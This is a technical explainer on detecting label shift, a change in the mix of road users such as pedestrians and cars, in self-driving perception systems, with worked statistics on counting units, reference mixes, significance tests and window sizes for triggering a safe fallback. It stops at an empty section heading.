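# Detecting a changed mix of road users in self-driving perception and falling back safely

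## What label shift is and why it matters to a self-driving car

The perception system of a self-driving car is the software that turns camera images and lidar returns (distances from laser pulses) into a list of the objects around the vehicle, each with a position and a class such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers train and validate it on recorded driving, but the proportion of each class on the road can differ from the proportion in those recordings. Statisticians call this change label shift, provided that each class still looks the same. For example, a city centre on a Saturday has more people on foot than a ring road on a Tuesday morning, so a detector that makes more mistakes on people than on cars will make more mistakes there, even though it is working as it did before. A vehicle can check for label shift by comparing how often its detector reports each class with how often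 it did so on the validation data. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the vehicle can drive more cautiously or stop driving.

### How a perception system names what it finds

Most designs split driving into steps. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) surveys safe designs using a layout in which perception feeds prediction of where each object will go next, prediction feeds planning, and planning feeds the controls for steering, acceleration and braking. The class of an object matters at every later step because a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a parked car, may move into the road at any moment.

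Perception usually relies on an object detector, a neural network trained on labelled images to locate and classify objects. Some detectors work in two stages, first proposing regions that might hold an object and then classifying each region. Others, such as the YOLO series, do both in a single pass. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, considers two-stage detectors too slow for real-time driving. Both types output a box and a score for each class for every detected object, and the highest-scoring class becomes the label.

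A pedestrian who waits ten seconds at a crossing gets a box in every frame, so counting boxes would count that person many times. Software therefore links each object's boxes across successive frames into a track, which is counted once. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) did this linking by hand for the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 twenty-second scenes from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Its some 12 million lidar boxes form about 113,000 tracks.

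### Label shift, covariate shift and new classes

Write x for what the sensors record of an object and y for its true class. Let p describe the data on which engineers validated the system, and q the road that the car is on now. Then p(y) is the reference mix, the share of each class in the validation data, and q(y) is the current class mix. Label shift means that

q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y).

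Under label shift, the mix of road users changes, but what each class looks like does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that this assumption is reasonable when the class causes the observation, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images. They also prove that a fixed detector's error rates for each class stay the same under the shift. Its output depends on the class only through the image, so if the distribution of pedestrian images is unchanged, the chance of labeling a pedestrian "car" is unchanged too. The shift changes only how much each class's error rate counts toward the overall rate.

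In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) give the example of a detector trained in one city and used in another, where the distribution of pedestrians and cars is very different. They add that the mix may also change continuously as a car crosses a single city. They use the example to motivate a training method that makes a classifier robust to many possible mixes, but their experiments use ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which are general image collections, not driving data. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) provides some evidence that real mixes differ this much. It compares labelled driving data from four US cities with an older dataset from one UK city. The US data have on average eight times as many annotations and thirty times as many cars, yet fewer cyclists. These are raw label counts, so they also reflect which streets the camera cars drove.

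Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x), while the right label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes it to lighting and weather, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Even if the mix of road users at a crossing is the same at noon and after dark, the detector may do much worse after dark. Under label shift, p(y|x) changes. A blurred upright shape at the roadside is more likely to be a person if it appears outside a stadium after a match than if it appears on a motorway verge, even if the pixels are identical.

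Research on monitoring has mostly focused on changes in appearance. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) make this point about traditional statistical methods in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) reports that most papers test their monitors by adding artificial disturbances to test images, which changes how a scene looks but generally not its mix of road users.

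A new class is a different problem. Cars in Bangalore and Hyderabad meet auto-rickshaws, so Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) had to add a label for them in *IDD*. Cityscapes, a standard benchmark of European streets, has no such label. The newer traffic-camera dataset *BMD-45* (2026) has separate classes for auto-rickshaws and for tempo-travellers, a kind of minibus. A detector without these classes cannot label these vehicles correctly and will output car, motorcycle or nothing. Lipton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every class that occurs on the road also occurs in the training data. The term "label shift" is not always used this way, though. Hodge and colleagues give the standard formula for it but illustrate it with a diagram in which a new class appears.

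Real places rarely change in only one of these ways. Varma and colleagues describe Indian roads that combine more motorcycles, more worn and varied vehicles, and new classes. In their introduction they report a far higher proportion of motorcycles than in Cityscapes, but when they later compare the number of traffic participants, they call the distribution similar. The answer may depend on whether one counts pixels or objects. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that when a hidden variable affects both the class and the appearance, neither label shift nor covariate shift strictly holds. Time of day is such a variable, because after dark there are fewer people on the pavement and they are harder to see. Pure label shift is therefore an approximation, and anyone who builds a monitor on it has to check how accurate it is.

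### What a changed mix does to the errors

Take a detector with only two classes. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. In the reference mix, 85% of tracks are cars and 15% are pedestrians. The detector labels 2% of cars as pedestrians and 10% of pedestrians as cars. (Real detectors also miss objects altogether and report some that are not there, which the example leaves out.) The average error weights each class's error rate by that class's share:

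0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% = 1.7% + 1.5% = 3.2%.

Now the car moves to a district where 25% of tracks are pedestrians, who look just as they did before:

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 1.5% + 2.5% = 4.0%.

The average error has risen by a quarter, although the system has not changed. The error rates for the two classes are still 2% and 10%, and a self-check of the cameras and computers would detect no fault. The new mix is plausible, since pedestrians make up about 23% of the camera tracks that Sun and colleagues count.

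The average error can never exceed the error rate of the weakest class, which is 10% in this example but may be very high in larger systems. Zhang and colleagues cite ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that gets about 24% of ImageNet wrong overall and around 80% wrong in certain classes. A change in the mix can also lower the average error, which drops to 2.4% in the example with 5% pedestrians. An alarm that detects only a change in the mix is therefore not enough to show that the car is in more danger.

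The average also hides who bears the errors:

| Per 1,000 tracks (illustrative) | 15% pedestrians | 25% pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled as pedestrians | 17 | 15 |
| Pedestrians labelled as cars | 15 | 25 |
| All wrong classes | 32 | 40 |

Mistakes about cars become slightly rarer, but mistakes about people go up by two thirds because more of the road users are now people, whom the detector classifies less accurately. Those mistakes will often be worse, since a planner that treats a person as a car will predict that the person moves like a car.

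Then there are the scores. A detector that learned from the reference mix has that mix built into them: where a shape could be either thing, the score tilts towards car, because cars were more common. Suppose that the image of a distant, half-hidden shape is four times as likely to arise from a pedestrian as from a car. By Bayes' rule the probability of a pedestrian at the reference mix is

4 × 0.15 / (4 × 0.15 + 0.85) ≈ 0.41,

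and the label is "car". At 25% pedestrians the same calculation gives

4 × 0.25 / (4 × 0.25 + 0.75) ≈ 0.57,

and "pedestrian" would be the better label. The detector still outputs 0.41. (This supposes that the scores behave like probabilities, which in neural networks they often do only roughly.) Lipton and colleagues tell the medical version. Their imaginary pneumonia predictor learned from data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease, and in January it flags 5%. They suspect that the true figure is higher still, because a classifier with an obsolete prior will underestimate pneumonia in the doubtful cases.

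A related effect occurs when whole vehicles are evaluated. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, addresses the problem that the same driving system can score differently in two rounds of road tests merely because the traffic situations came in different proportions. For instance, one round might include more of one kind of cut-in, where another car pulls into the lane just ahead. The paper deals with the mix of traffic situations, whereas label shift concerns the mix of object classes. Its method also analyzes logs after the drive, to compare software versions fairly, while an on-board monitor has to decide as the car is moving.

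### From a count to an alarm to an action

No single track can reveal label shift, because one pedestrian is unremarkable both before and after the mix of road users changes. Hindy and colleagues distinguish an anomaly, which is a single rare event, from a gradual shift in distribution, which shows only over many observations. A monitor therefore runs its test on a window of recent tracks.

A significance test assumes that nothing has changed, which is called the null hypothesis, and measures how surprising the counts would be if that were true. Suppose for simplicity that the monitor knows the true class of every track. In a window of 200 tracks, the reference mix gives 30 pedestrians on average, though chance alone will often give 25 or 36. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 40 or more. If the share of pedestrians is still 15%, about 3% of windows give a false alarm. If the share has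 risen to 25%, about 96% of windows raise an alarm, which is the test's power against a change of that size. A lower threshold increases both power and false alarms. A shorter window reduces power. With 50 tracks and an alarm at 13 pedestrians, the false-alarm rate stays near 3%, but the power falls to about one half. These figures are illustrative too, and they assume that tracks arrive independently, which isn't true of people walking in groups.

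Designers can set a limit on the chance of a false alarm in advance. With the monitor in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), they choose a small probability, and the chance that the monitor ever issues a warning stays below it as long as nothing has changed.

The right response to an alarm depends on the conditions the car was designed for. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside it, and they give levels of rain and maximum wind speed as examples of its limits. A car can stay within all such limits and still meet a class mix far from the reference, for example on a dry, familiar street when a concert lets out. Fallback is what the vehicle does when it can no longer rely on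 normal automated driving, which is to slow down, hand over control or stop safely.

The detector labels each track, and the monitor counts those labels over a window. The counts include the detector's errors, because the true classes are not available on the road. A test compares the counts with the reference, and the monitor raises an alarm if the difference passes the threshold. An engineer or another piece of software then has to work out the cause before the vehicle either carries on or begins a fallback.

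In 2019, Cheng and colleagues listed "Monitor the distribution of predicted classes" among their techniques. They suggest comparing the k most recent data points with the 2k most recent, because a network that learned under one distribution may not perform well under another. The last open problem in their survey is how to go from monitoring a system at run time to enforcing safe behaviour. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) takes up that problem by connecting a monitor's alarm to a controller that carries out a fallback. Its safety guarantee requires the fallback to begin no later than the perception fault. Label shift has no comparable moment when the fault begins. In the illustrative case, the error rate rises from 3.2% to 4.0%, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough to slow down the car.

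## Deciding what to count and what counts as normal

Before running any test, an engineer has to decide what counts as one observation, how much new information each observation adds, and which class mix is normal for the street the car is on. A mistake in these decisions can ruin an otherwise sound test. In the first example below, it raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 92%.

### Frames, detections or tracks

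A detector's boxes (the detections) and the frames that contain a pedestrian are both bad units for a test. They are the easiest things to count because detectors work frame by frame, as *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) points out.

Take the illustrative window of 200 tracks again, with its 30 pedestrians on average, and let each track last 100 frames. The number of pedestrians has a standard deviation of

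√(200 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 5.

Someone who counts boxes has 20,000 observations and expects 3,000 pedestrian boxes, with a standard deviation of

√(20,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 50.

A test for a change in either direction, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, then raises an alarm when the count is more than 99 boxes away from 3,000. Each pedestrian adds 100 boxes, so the alarm stays off only when there are exactly 30 pedestrians, which happens in about 8% of windows.

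A hundred boxes per object is realistic. Sun and colleagues labeled their lidar data ten times a second and got 2.8 million boxes for 23,000 pedestrian tracks, or about 120 per track.

Counting boxes also distorts the mix, because road users that stay in view longer get more boxes. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) labelled five frames a second in forty-second videos uploaded by US drivers. A bus gets about 45 boxes, a car 27 and a person 18. The table compares BDD100K's counts with those of the Waymo data, the older German dataset KITTI, and nuScenes, which the self-driving company nuTonomy recorded in Boston and Singapore. The KITTI figures and the nuScenes label counts come from *Single-Stage Object Detection from Top-View Grid Maps on Custom Sensor Setups* (2020), and the averages per frame come from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019).

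| Dataset and unit | Cars or vehicles | Pedestrians | Pedestrians per 100 of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes | 2.6 million cars | 440,000 | 14 |
| BDD100K, tracks | 97,000 cars | 24,000 | 20 |
| Waymo, lidar boxes | 6.1 million vehicles | 2.8 million | 31 |
| Waymo, lidar tracks | 60,000 vehicles | 23,000 | 28 |
| Waymo, camera tracks | 194,000 vehicles | 58,000 | 23 |
| nuScenes, boxes | 493,322 cars | 222,164 | 31 |
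| nuScenes, average per labelled frame | 20 vehicles | 7 | 26 |
| KITTI, boxes | 28,742 cars | 4,487 | 14 |

Counting boxes instead of tracks lowers the pedestrian share in BDD100K and raises it in the Waymo data, so no fixed correction will convert box shares into track shares. This may be because a dashcam keeps the cars ahead in view for a long time and passes people on the pavement quickly, while Waymo's lidar covers all directions. The pedestrian share of tracks also depends on the sensor, differing by five percentage points between Waymo's lidar data, where annotators labelled everything within 75 metres, and its camera images, where they labelled everything visible.

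The choice of classes also changes the figures. Pedestrians are only 19% of all nuScenes labels, because traffic cones and barriers are also labelled and make up more than a fifth of the total. A monitor that used the same classes would report a changed mix every time the car passed roadworks. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts about 166,000 persons and 333,000 vehicles in nuImages, the companion set of still images, but its count of persons includes riders.

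Counting tracks can also introduce errors. When a van hides a pedestrian for two seconds, the tracker may start a new track afterwards and count the same person twice. Yu and colleagues found 49,418 occlusions in their tracking data. Sun and colleagues' simple baseline tracker confuses identities in 0.49% of pedestrian boxes and 0.14% of vehicle boxes. They consider this quite low, and it is low per box, but with 120 boxes per pedestrian it comes to roughly 0.6 confusions per pedestrian track, compared with 0.14 per vehicle track. Some of these are swaps between two existing tracks, which don't change the count, but the rest inflate the number of pedestrians more than the number of cars.

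The reference mix should come from running the car's own detector and tracker over the validation recordings, not from hand-drawn labels, so that double counts and missed objects affect both sides of the comparison. Both sides also have to use the same rule for when to count a track. Counting a track as soon as the tracker confirms it is fast, but the class may then rest on a few boxes of a distant object. Waiting until the object leaves view gives a better label but delays the count. A majority vote on the class over the first second or so is a reasonable compromise.

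### Why tracks are not independent

A family at a crossing adds four pedestrians at once, and a queue at a traffic light adds a dozen cars. Suppose the tracks come in scenes, with m tracks in each. Let X be 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for a car, so that each X has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the share of pedestrians. Let r be the correlation between any two tracks in the same scene, and suppose that separate scenes are independent. The number of pedestrians in a scene is the sum of m such X's. Its variance is the sum of m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each rσ²:

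Var = mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² [1 + (m − 1)r].

Independent tracks would give mσ². Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. It carries over to any number of equal scenes, so n tracks hold as much information about the mix as

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. With m = 10 and r = 0.2 (both illustrative) the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and 784 tracks are worth 784 / 2.8 = 280. The standard deviation of the pedestrian share is then 2.1 percentage points, while a test that treats the tracks as independent assumes 1.3. If an engineer set that test to a 5% false-alarm rate, it would really have one of about 24%.

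The frame-counting mistake is the extreme case of the same formula. A hundred boxes of one pedestrian always agree, so r = 1, the design effect is 100, and the boxes are equivalent to one observation.

More tracks from the same scene soon stop helping, because a scene is never worth more than 1/r independent tracks, however large m becomes. At r = 0.2 that limit is five. If the 784 tracks came from 28 scenes of 28 tracks each, they would be worth only about 120. Real scenes are larger. Yu and colleagues have 131,000 tracks in 1,600 forty-second clips, or about 82 per clip. At r = 0.2 such a clip would be worth fewer than five independent tracks. The correlation is probably weaker over a scene of that size, since people at opposite ends of a street have less to do with each other, but even at r = 0.05 the clip would be worth only about 16.

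So an engineer has to measure r, and can do so from the reference recordings. If the tracks in each ten-track scene were independent, the pedestrian share would vary from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With r = 0.2, it is 19 points. The engineer can compute the actual standard deviation and solve for r. Because real scenes differ in size, it is safer to resample than to use the formula. This means drawing whole scenes at random from the recordings, with replacement, computing the pedestrian share, and repeating this a few thousand times to find the spread of the results. A car on the road has no ready-made scenes, so its drive has to be cut into blocks, for instance of 200 metres, long enough that neighbouring blocks are nearly independent.

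In the Waymo data, the share of pedestrians differs considerably between two sets of suburban scenes. Sun and colleagues group Phoenix and Mountain View together as suburbs and split the scenes into a training and a validation set. Pedestrians make up 10% of the labelled vehicles and pedestrians in the suburban training scenes and 16% in the validation scenes. The suburban validation scenes contain 658,000 boxes, and if these were independent, chance would move the share by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. But the boxes come from only 114 scenes, and a handful of crowded ones would be enough to explain the gap.

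### One reference mix or many

A street outside a school at three in the afternoon has a different class mix from a motorway at night, and both mixes are normal. Pedestrians make up 41% of the vehicles and pedestrians that Sun and colleagues label in their San Francisco training scenes, four times the suburban figure. Yu and colleagues count 1.2 persons per image in BDD100K and 7.0 in Cityscapes, and attribute the difference to the motorways and other non-city scenes in BDD100K. Caesar and colleagues note that their night scenes contain very few objects.

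A monitor with a single reference for all of these places raises false alarms in some and misreads real changes in others. If pedestrians are 45% of tracks outside the school, 1% on the motorway and 15% overall (illustrative figures), a monitor that uses the overall mix as its reference raises an alarm at the school every afternoon. On the motorway, the pedestrian share may jump from 1% to 8% because people have left their cars after a crash. This increase matters, but 8% is still below the 15% reference, so the monitor registers a shortage of pedestrians.

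The remedy is to keep a reference mix for each context, such as a road type at a certain time of day. A single test can still cover a window that spans several contexts. The monitor looks up the expected pedestrian share for each track's context and adds up these shares to get the expected number of pedestrians in the window, which it can compare with the actual number.

Dividing the data into finer contexts quickly leaves too little in each. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes, of which 10% are from Holland Village in Singapore, 11.6% are at night and 19.4% are in rain. If night and rain were spread evenly over the districts, a reference for Holland Village on a rainy night would rest on about two scenes. Even with 50 independent tracks, a reference pedestrian share of 15% has a standard error of five percentage points, which is hardly precise enough to distinguish 15% from 25%, the change in the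 running example.

A common way out is to pull each thin reference towards a broader one. Let n be the effective number of tracks in the narrow context and k a constant that sets how much weight the broader context gets:

reference = (n × own share + k × broader share) / (n + k).

If n = 50 and k = 100, and the share is 30% for this district at this hour and 18% for its road type in general, the reference is 22%. Engineers can choose the k that best predicts the mix on held-out drives. It is sensible to start with a few contexts, such as three road types by day and by night, and to split a context further only where the shares clearly differ and both parts have enough scenes.

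Chapman, Dayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Class Distribution Shift for Reliable Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, replace the list of contexts with a prediction. They use CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase, with phrases such as "a photo of" plus a class name. They fit a regression to the scores on labelled images and use it to predict the class mix of unlabelled ones. They tested it on pairs of driving datasets, including Cityscapes against BDD100K by day and by night. The first version consistently underestimated how far the mix had moved, so they squared the predicted relative change. The resulting prediction was generally three to four times closer to the true mix than the labelled data's mix was, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

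They aim to retrain detectors, though they suggest that run-time monitoring might benefit too. However, the score for "a photo of a person" presumably rises when the image contains more people, so a monitor's reference mix predicted from such scores would shift with the change the monitor should report. A map, a clock and a calendar of local events are cruder guides to context, but they do not depend on who is in the street.

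Context references also change what the word "normal" covers. With 45% pedestrians, the average error of the illustrative detector is

0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 10% = 5.6%,

against 3.2% at the overall reference mix. The monitor is right to stay silent outside the school, since the mix there is the usual one, but somebody must have judged beforehand that 5.6% is acceptable on that street. An engineer should therefore record an error rate alongside the mix for every context. Where the validation data contain no school streets, there is no reference for them, and borrowing the overall one only hides the gap.

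A detector's performance can depend on where it is used. Caesar and colleagues found that three detectors scored between 1% and 8% lower on the Singapore part of the nuScenes validation data than on the whole set. They think the likely causes are that objects look different in Singapore and the United States and that the label distributions differ, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

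Public datasets can't replace a company's own reference mix, mostly because of how people chose the scenes. The nuScenes team picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, favouring dense traffic, rare classes and dangerous situations. Selecting validation data this way is sensible for finding errors, but it gives a company a reference mix that no ordinary street will match. The company needs to include some unselected driving in its validation data and should take the reference mix from that.

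### Shares and rates

Each road user type's share of traffic doesn't show how much traffic there is. Suppose the self-driving car meets 85 cars and 15 pedestrians a minute. If all traffic doubles, it meets 170 cars and 30 pedestrians, and pedestrians are still 15% of the total. A test on shares can't detect this change, even though the detector now makes 6.4 errors a minute instead of 3.2 and labels 3 pedestrians a minute as cars instead of 1.5.

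The reverse also happens:

| Per minute (illustrative) | Usual traffic | All traffic doubles | Fewer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 85 | 170 | 45 |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Pedestrian share | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Average error | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Errors | 3.2 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Pedestrians labelled as cars | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The last column shows a quiet evening with fewer cars than before but the same number of pedestrians. The pedestrian share and the average error match those of the busier district in the running example, but there are fewer errors in total. A monitor that records only shares cannot distinguish this evening from a street that has filled with people, so it also needs to record the count of each class per minute or per kilometre.

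The choice between counting per minute and per kilometre depends on whether the car or the thing it counts is moving. A car that drives past a row of parked cars at 50 km/h meets five times as many per minute as it does at 10 km/h, but the same number per kilometre. When the car waits at a crossing, it covers no distance while people keep walking past, so the number of pedestrians per kilometre grows without limit. Parked vehicles are therefore best counted by distance, and people who cross in front of a waiting car by time. The car's speed can also change each group's share of the total, since a faster car passes more parked vehicles for every person who walks by. Speed should therefore be one of the contexts, along with road type and hour.

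Counts per minute also depend on how far the sensors see. *Argoverse 2* (2023), a dataset with 30 object categories, averages 75 labelled boxes per lidar frame, compared with 61 in the Waymo data and 33 in nuScenes. Range may partly explain the difference, because 14% of Argoverse 2's boxes lie beyond 75 metres, compared with fewer than 1% in the other two. Distance also changes each class's share of the count. In nuScenes, pedestrians and bicycles get fewer labels beyond 100 metres, and they usually have fewer lidar points on them than a car does. If rain shortens the sensors' range, a monitor that counts everything in sight may report a changed mix even though the traffic is the same. The monitor should count only objects that come within a fixed distance, short enough for the detector to find every class reliably.

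### Rare classes

Counting fails for some road users, such as those in wheelchairs. The *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset's labels, lists 503 wheelchair boxes, or 0.04% of the total, and 1,072 stroller boxes. The annotators labelled each twenty-second scene twice a second, so one person can account for about 40 boxes, and the 503 could come from as few as thirteen people. Caesar and colleagues dropped classes with fewer than 10,000 labels from their detection benchmark, including the wheelchair class. A detector trained on the benchmark's ten classes therefore cannot output a wheelchair label, and a monitor that counts its outputs will never count a wheelchair.

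Even a detector with a label for wheelchair users would not help much in testing for a changed mix. If 0.04% of tracks are wheelchair users, a window of 200 tracks contains 0.08 of them on average. A test that raised an alarm at the first sighting would give a false alarm in about 8% of windows, and if the true share tripled, it would raise an alarm in only 21%. Cyclists are more common, but at 620 of some 84,000 road-user tracks in the Waymo data, there are still only one or two per window.

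Merging rare classes into a larger one makes the counts usable but can violate the label shift assumption. The nuScenes benchmark, for example, has one pedestrian class for adults, children, construction workers and police officers. Outside a school, that class contains more children, who are smaller and whom a detector may miss or mislabel more often. The appearance of the class then changes along with its share, which label shift rules out. The assumption would hold if children were a separate class, but there might then be too few of them to test.

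For the rarest classes, it makes more sense to drop the test, because a planner should give wheelchair users room whether or not there are more of them than usual that day. It is still useful to know whether a city has more wheelchair users than the validation data, and a company can find out from several months of logs from its whole fleet.

### How long a window

The sample size a test needs depends on the smallest change it has to detect and on the false-alarm rate, but the window's length also has to suit the street. At 100 tracks a minute, collecting 784 tracks takes about eight minutes. In that time, a car at 30 km/h covers about four kilometres and may pass through several districts. The context references account for the usual differences between districts. A local change is harder to detect, because the car may leave the affected street before the window fills.

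Long windows are also slow to show a change because they still contain tracks from before it. Suppose the pedestrian share jumps from 15% to 25%. Two minutes later, only a quarter of an eight-minute window is new, and its average share is 17.5%, which is hard to tell from chance. A two-minute window contains only new tracks by then, but with 200 of them it can detect only large changes. An engineer can run a short and a long window side by side if the threshold allows for the extra false alarms.

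A window of fixed duration collects many tracks downtown and almost none on a country road at night. Fixing the number of tracks instead keeps the count steady, but a single crowd can fill the window while the car waits three minutes at a busy junction. Since the number of separate scenes limits the information, the safest rule is to require both a minimum number of tracks and a minimum number of blocks of road. Getting 280 independent tracks from clips like those in BDD100K would take almost forty minutes of driving at r = 0.2 and about twelve at r = 0.05.

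A fleet can shorten this wait. Ten cars reporting counts from the same district collect scenes ten times as fast as one, provided they don't all count the same crowd.

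## Testing one window of detections for a changed mix

A monitor can count only the detector's labels, and in the running example 3.2% of those are wrong even when nothing has changed. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues proved that such labels are still enough to detect label shift. They called the test black box shift detection because it uses the detector's outputs and requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

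### Why predicted labels are enough

The proof assumes pure label shift with no new classes, and a detector whose confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that no class's pattern of predicted labels is a weighted sum of the other classes' patterns. Under these assumptions, the true class mix has changed if and only if the mix of predicted labels has.

Write ŷ for the label that the detector outputs and C(ŷ, y) for the chance that an object of class y gets the label ŷ. Error rates for each class stay the same under label shift, so the same C applies to the validation data and to the road:

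p(ŷ) = Σ C(ŷ, y) p(y) and q(ŷ) = Σ C(ŷ, y) q(y),

where the sums run over the true classes y. Subtracting one from the other gives

q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = Σ C(ŷ, y) [q(y) − p(y)].

If the true mix has not changed, every bracket is zero, so the left side is zero too. Conversely, suppose the left side is zero for every label. Then the brackets are weights that combine the columns of C into zero. When C is invertible, this requires every weight to be zero, so q(y) = p(y) for every class. A class missing from the validation data has no column in C, so the proof has to exclude it.

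In the two-class example, the detector labels 90% of pedestrians and 2% of cars as pedestrians. If π is the true share of pedestrians, the share of pedestrian labels is

0.90π + 0.02(1 − π) = 0.02 + 0.88π.

This gives 15.2% at the reference mix of 15% pedestrians and 24.0% when pedestrians make up 25%. A detector that gave the pedestrian label to cars and pedestrians equally often would have a factor of zero instead of 0.88, so its labels would carry no information about the mix.

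With more classes, the matrix can fail for only some of them. A detector might label both cyclists and motorcyclists as "cyclist" 70% of the time and "motorcyclist" 30% of the time. If motorcyclists replaced half the cyclists, the label counts would not change. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes or using the detector's scores instead of its labels. They also propose using the matrix's smallest singular value to measure how close it is to this failure. Engineers can compute this value from the validation data before the car drives.

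Missed objects do not invalidate the argument as long as the detector keeps missing the same fraction of each class. A change in appearance is more serious, because it can cancel the effect of a changed mix on the label counts. Suppose that at dusk the share of pedestrians rises to 25% but the detector now labels only 55% of them correctly. The share of pedestrian labels is then 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 2% ≈ 15.2%, the same as the reference. The average error rises from 3.2% to almost 13%, but no test on label counts can detect the change.

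### Turning the counts into an alarm

With two classes, the test is a binomial test on the number of pedestrian labels. A window of 280 independent tracks contains 280 × 0.152 ≈ 43 of them on average at the reference mix, with a standard deviation of

√(280 × 0.152 × 0.848) ≈ 6.0.

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor should raise an alarm when a window has 27 or fewer pedestrian labels, or 59 or more. The 1% applies to each window, so a car that repeats the test all day will have many false alarms.

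For more than two classes, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed count O of each label with its expected count E:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose a three-class detector normally outputs 83% car, 15% pedestrian and 2% cyclist labels (illustrative figures again). In 280 tracks, the expected counts are 232.4, 42 and 5.6. If the actual counts are 212, 56 and 12, then

X² = 1.8 + 4.7 + 7.3 = 13.8,

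which is above the 1% threshold of 9.2 for three classes. Over half of the total comes from about six extra cyclists. The division by E makes the test very sensitive to rare classes, and once an expected count falls below about five the standard threshold becomes unreliable. An engineer can then merge classes or find the threshold by simulation.

The chi-squared test also spreads its power over every class. With ten classes, it needs about 75% more tracks to detect a given change in pedestrians than a test on pedestrians alone. Engineers who are mainly concerned about pedestrians should therefore test that class separately.

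### How many tracks the test needs

Let p₀ = 0.152 and p₁ = 0.240 be the shares of pedestrian labels before and after the change. The share in a window of n independent tracks has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Under the normal approximation, a two-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate puts its threshold 2.576 standard deviations from p₀. For 90% power, p₁ has to lie another 1.282 of its own standard deviations beyond the threshold. So

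p₁ − p₀ = [2.576 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √n,

and therefore

n = (0.925 + 0.547)² / 0.088² ≈ 280.

If the monitor had the true classes, the same calculation with 15% and 25% would give about 220 tracks, so the detector's mistakes add about 60. If the detector mislabelled 40% of pedestrians and 10% of cars, the factor would drop from 0.88 to 0.50 and the test would need about 920 tracks.

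| Change in true share (illustrative) | Independent tracks | Real tracks, design effect 2.8 | Time at 100 tracks a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 15% to 35% | 75 | 210 | 2 minutes |
| Pedestrians, 15% to 25% | 280 | 784 | 8 minutes |
| Pedestrians, 15% to 20% | 1,060 | 3,000 | 30 minutes |
| Pedestrians, 15% to 17% | 6,400 | 18,000 | 3 hours |
| Cyclists, 1% to 2% | 2,500 | 7,000 | 70 minutes |

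Halving the change roughly quadruples the window, because n depends on the square of the difference. For rare classes, even a doubling is hard to detect. The cyclist row is calculated for a detector that recognises 90% of cyclists and labels only 0.2% of everything else as a cyclist. If it mislabelled 2% instead, about two thirds of its cyclist labels would be wrong, and the test would need about 5,900 independent tracks.

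All these figures apply when the reference share is known exactly. If it is estimated from 2,800 effective tracks, the window needs about 310 effective tracks instead of 280. If it is estimated from 560, the window needs about 500. If it is estimated from fewer than about 250, no window is long enough, because the uncertainty in the reference alone is too large.

### Testing scores instead of labels

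The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the tracks' scores instead of their labels, which are the same for a pedestrian score of 0.51 and one of 0.99. For each value z, it computes the fraction of tracks with a score of at most z in the window and in the reference. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two fractions across all values of z. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 1.63/√n.

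This test is weaker than counting when only the mix changes. If pedestrians rise from 15% to 25% of tracks, only a tenth of the tracks change class, so the gap cannot exceed 0.10 except by chance. At the score where the label switches, the gap is 0.088. With 280 tracks the threshold is 0.097, so the test will miss the change in many windows. It needs up to about 610 tracks for 90% power. The test loses power because it looks at every possible score, while the count uses one cut-off that happens to separate the two classes well. However, the test can also detect changes that never alter a label, such as a general drop in confidence in fog. This makes it a better general alarm, though its alarms are harder to trace to the mix.

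### What the experiments found

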